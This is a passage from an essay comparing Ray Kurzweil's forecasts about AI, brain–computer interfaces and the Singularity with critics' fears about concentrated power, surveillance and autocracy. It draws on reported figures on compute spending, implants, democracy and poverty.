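A dictator's surveillance system is a form of misuse, which better alignment would not prevent. The Cato reviewer, who shares Kurzweil's dislike of restrictive regulation, worried that Kurzweil does not recognise that governments may use AI to watch and censor their people. Kurzweil had warned of a similar danger in 2001, when he said a government could use nanobots to control thoughts. The criticism is more convincing when applied to his remedies, which include voluntary principles for AI developers and a pledge by countries not to build weapons that choose their own targets. The United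 States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken that pledge.

The Tyee, a Canadian magazine, went further and called Kurzweil's faith in technology "largely totalitarian", partly because he presents immortality as inescapable without asking ordinary people whether they want it. That word is too strong, since a forecast doesn't force anyone to do anything. But competition could make the technology hard to refuse. If every employer preferred applicants with brain implants, someone who refused one might be unable to earn a living, even if no law required it.

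### Where the two sides agree and differ

Kurzweil and the transhumanists who fear a Negative Singularity both expect AI to become far more capable than people. Both think it could cure diseases and end poverty, but also that it could kill everyone, and neither side regards the outcome as settled. They differ mainly over five premises. The fearful answers in the table come from several writers, few of whom would accept them all.

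| Premise | Kurzweil's answer | The fearful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the technology | Almost everyone, because prices keep falling | A few owners keep the strongest systems and decide who may use them |
| Whether people merge with AI | Yes, from the 2030s, so AI will be part of us | Machines become powerful first, and the people who merge early gain power over the rest |
| Whether defence keeps pace with attack | Yes, because AI also improves the defences | One successful attack may be enough, and rulers can use the defences against their own people |
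| Whether institutions improve | Yes, as wealth and communication spread | Not reliably, because AI lets rulers manage without public support |
| Whether people can steer the outcome | Yes, with sound principles and safety research | Only if they can restrain competition, which may require limits on AI itself |

### Who gets the technology

Kurzweil wants the powers of AI to be distributed equally, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. He thinks anyone who expects wealthy elites to hoard the new abundance has misunderstood it. Honigmann replied by asking whether Kurzweil had ever met any of the wealthy elite.

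Kurzweil has been largely right about consumer products, including AI. In 2005 he predicted that by 2025 a new technology would take only two or three years to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson found a much shorter delay between the best closed models and the best that anyone can download. A student in Lagos can therefore use a model nearly as good as those at the frontier if she has access to a powerful enough computer.

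The computers are much harder to get. According to Tom's Hardware, four companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. The student may be able to run one copy of a model while one of these companies runs a million, which can do much more research or write much more propaganda. A comparison of published models can't show how far ahead a company's unreleased ones are.

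As Sandberg argued in 1998, the importance of a lead depends on how fast everyone is improving. A developer four months ahead is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every year, and 16 times as capable if they double every month. The faster progress that Kurzweil hopes for could therefore turn a harmless lead into a decisive one.

Companies may also withhold the most dangerous abilities. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. This precaution was sensible, but it illustrates a conflict in Kurzweil's position. He wants everyone to share the powers of AI, yet his chapter on peril gives good reasons not to let everyone design a virus. Somebody has to choose who may use such abilities, and falling prices do not determine who should make that choice.

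### Whether people will merge with AI

Kurzweil's main answer to the fear of hostile machines is that AI will extend people rather than compete with them. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. He also wrote in 2024 that within a decade simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do now.

Such interfaces exist, but very few people have them. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counted about 26 people with an implant from Musk's company Neuralink and 15 with one from its rival Synchron. Neuralink's device picks up signals from neurons through 64 thin wires and sends the data to a phone or tablet. Its users, who all have severe disabilities, can text friends and play video games without using their hands. This helps them a great deal, but the computer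 they control does not do any of their thinking for them.

The two companies now have 41 recipients between them, up from 17 a year earlier. At that growth rate, about 110,000 people would have implants by 2035, and a billion by around 2046. Growth in a small medical trial is a poor guide to later sales, and a cheap device that needed no surgery might spread much faster. But no brain implant is on the American market yet, and one executive in the field told Forlini that regulators might first approve one within three or four years.

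Kurzweil is now helping to develop such a device. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he had become an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company. It hopes to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a headset. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* notes that the headset shown at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. According to Inc. Russia, the company has raised $27 million and is still testing its technology on mice.

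Even if Kurzweil's schedule holds, AI will reach human level before people can merge with it. In his April 2026 talk, he expected human-level AI by 2029, the first merging of brain and AI in the early 2030s, and a version without surgery in the mid to late 2030s. For several years, AI would therefore be a separate and very powerful tool owned by somebody. A coup of the kind Forethought's researchers described could happen in that time. The gap could also be longer, because Kurzweil's predictions have been more accurate about computers than about medicine, and merging depends on both.

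Kurzweil has argued that AI will reflect our values because it will be us. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard asked which of us Kurzweil meant, and expected the wealthy and powerful to enhance their minds first. If a thousand people had greatly enhanced minds for five years before anyone else, the rest of humanity would have to hope that those thousand had good values.

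Merging would also give the owner of the system unusual access to its users. According to Worth's *The Accelerationist and the Steward*, Kurzweil expects that people won't know whether an idea came from their own brain or from the computer. They also couldn't tell, then, whether a company or a government had put it there. The legal scholar Nita Farahany has warned of a milder version, in which employers use brain signals to check whether their staff are concentrating. Forlini reports that Farahany doubts the public would tolerate punishment on that basis, but people under a dictatorship might have no choice.

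Some critics doubt that a person would survive merging with AI. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you." If she is right, people could unknowingly end their own lives by enhancing themselves. Philosophers have long disagreed about such cases, and nobody knows how to test the claim. But people also change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, and nobody thinks the child has died, so gradual change may be less of a threat than Schneider fears.

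### Whether defences keep up

Kurzweil expects defences against harmful AI to become more sophisticated as AI does. He still recommends a rapid response to new viruses and now expects that scientists could read a virus's genes in about a day.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested part of this idea. Scientists published the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and one company designed its vaccine within days. But no regulator approved a fully tested vaccine until December, by which time about 1.5 million people had died. Most of the delay came from testing the vaccine and learning to make it in quantity. Kurzweil hopes that simulated trials will replace trials on people. That could save many months if doctors trusted the simulations, though a terrorist could release a virus without waiting for any trial.

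Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging case. By the Cato Institute's count, the number of active warheads fell 85 per cent, from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440. This was mainly the result of treaties and inspections agreed between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and of the end of the Cold War, which gave both sides less reason to keep so many warheads. Better defences played a smaller part. The remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people.

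In both examples, Kurzweil's third premise depends on the last two in the table. A vaccine needs a government that will distribute it fairly, and arms control needs rivals who can reach an agreement. Hibbard proposed that law-abiding AIs could help find and eliminate AIs that break the rules, though he admitted this would be very difficult. Even if it worked, everyone would depend on whoever wrote the rules.

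### Whether institutions improve

Kurzweil's optimism about democracy goes back at least to 1990. *Ray Kurzweil in 2006* (2018) describes his forecast that mobile phones and fax machines would weaken authoritarian governments by ending their control over information. He correctly predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, though it was already in trouble. Gorbachev told Kurzweil in 2005 that decentralised electronic communication had been "a big factor" in fostering democracy there. His testimony fits Caplan's view that such regimes change when their leaders see how people live elsewhere.

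The longer record also supports Kurzweil's optimism. In 1800, almost no country was a democracy by today's standards. According to data collected by the economist Max Roser and reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Good News*, most countries were democratic by 2012, after a sharp rise when the Soviet bloc collapsed.

More recent figures are worse. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in about twenty years that it had found more autocracies than democracies. It also estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Honigmann, too, noted that recent events had reversed the trend Kurzweil describes.

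Democracy's current retreat may not end the longer trend, since democracy also retreated in the 1920s and 1930s and then recovered. But that retreat lasted about twenty years, roughly the time left before 2045, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity. Waiting for a recovery would be more reasonable if he expected it much later. If his dates are right, the governments that matter most will be those in office when human-level AI arrives, and an average over two centuries is little help in predicting what they will be like.

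AI may also affect democracy differently from the fax machine, because it can read messages for a censor as well as carry them. Kurzweil's 1990 example is not evidence about that use, and the results of Beraja and colleagues from China suggest that AI can strengthen autocratic control.

### Whether anyone can steer the outcome

Kurzweil and his critics both say that people should guide AI towards a good result, but they disagree about how much control is possible. In a republished essay, Chalmers (2016) argued that even a small chance of a Singularity is a good reason to ask what forms it might take and whether we can influence them.

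Kurzweil hopes that responsible developers, sensible rules and the wide distribution of AI will be enough to keep it safe. But The Tyee quotes him admitting that nobody can foresee how a machine vastly more powerful than a human brain will behave. If so, principles that companies adopt beforehand may not help much. He would answer that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to keep up. Human control of AI would then depend on people merging with it, which is currently the least advanced part of his plan.

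It is also unclear who should steer AI. In the *Fortune* feature, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks whose values AI should follow if parts of humanity disagree. Kurzweil's phrase about the values of humanity as a whole does not answer this. If half the world wanted AI to enforce religious law and the other half did not, no AI could satisfy everyone, though a world with several governments might let each half live as it wished.

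A contributor to a collection from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) thought that survival probably requires countries to restrict AI that can outthink us until alignment catches up. That would be much harder if nothing can slow technical progress, as Kurzweil has long maintained. Nuclear history suggests that agreements can limit a technology that a few states control. But those agreements took decades, and Diplomatic Courier's *AI Futurist Runs Amok* predicts that human-level AI will arrive before the US Congress has dealt with its effects on the economy and democracy.

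### Does faster progress mean a better result?

Kurzweil claims both that AI will advance very quickly and that the result will be good, and his defenders and critics often treat these as one claim. He could be right about the speed and wrong about the result, or the good result could come later than he predicts.

Suppose someone sees a 20 per cent chance of a Singularity by 2045 and thinks it would be equally likely to go well or badly. New evidence of rapid progress then persuades her that the chance is 60 per cent. Her estimates of the chance of a good Singularity and of a bad one by 2045 should each rise from 10 to 30 per cent. To think a good one more likely than a bad one, she needs different evidence, such as better safety research or stronger limits on governments.

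The speed of progress could still raise or lower the odds of a good outcome. If progress is fast, a sick person may live to see a cure, but voters and courts get less time to correct mistakes. On Kurzweil's dates, only four American presidential elections would take place between human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil's best argument for a good outcome comes from history. Earlier technologies also frightened people, and most eventually spread and made lives better. The Cato Institute repeats his figures that the share of the world's people in extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018, and that 87 per cent of adults can now read. Parents in almost every country are far less likely to lose a baby than their great-grandparents were. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that machines would leave most people worse off was wrong, and a critic has to explain why AI should be different.

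Honigmann replied that each of these technologies will at first create losers faster than it improves society, and that nobody lives in the long run. This is a good argument for helping people who lose their jobs, but it allows that things may turn out well later. A stronger reply is that people can grow richer without becoming freer. Much of the fall in extreme poverty was in China, where people are much better off than their grandparents but still cannot vote out their government. This appears as a success in Kurzweil's figures, and on poverty it was one, but the figures would look equally good under a permanent dictatorship that fed everybody.

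The best answer to Kurzweil's optimism is that past gains came while the powerful still needed most people as workers, soldiers and customers, and that AI may remove this need, as Drexler warned in 1986. Native Californians are an example of a group that the owners of better technology did not need. After the gold rush began in 1848, settlers mostly wanted their land rather than their work. Average wealth in California rose and the state built railways, but disease, hunger and killing reduced the Native population from about 150,000 to about 30,000 in roughly twenty-five years.

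Kurzweil could fairly object that the settlers were fighting over scarce land and gold. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* sets out his view that cheap energy, food and housing will end the competition for physical needs and leave people to look for purpose and meaning. If he is right, the owners of AI will have much less reason to take from others. But rulers also compete for power, which stays scarce even when food is cheap, and a ruler who fears a rebellion may keep well-fed people under surveillance.
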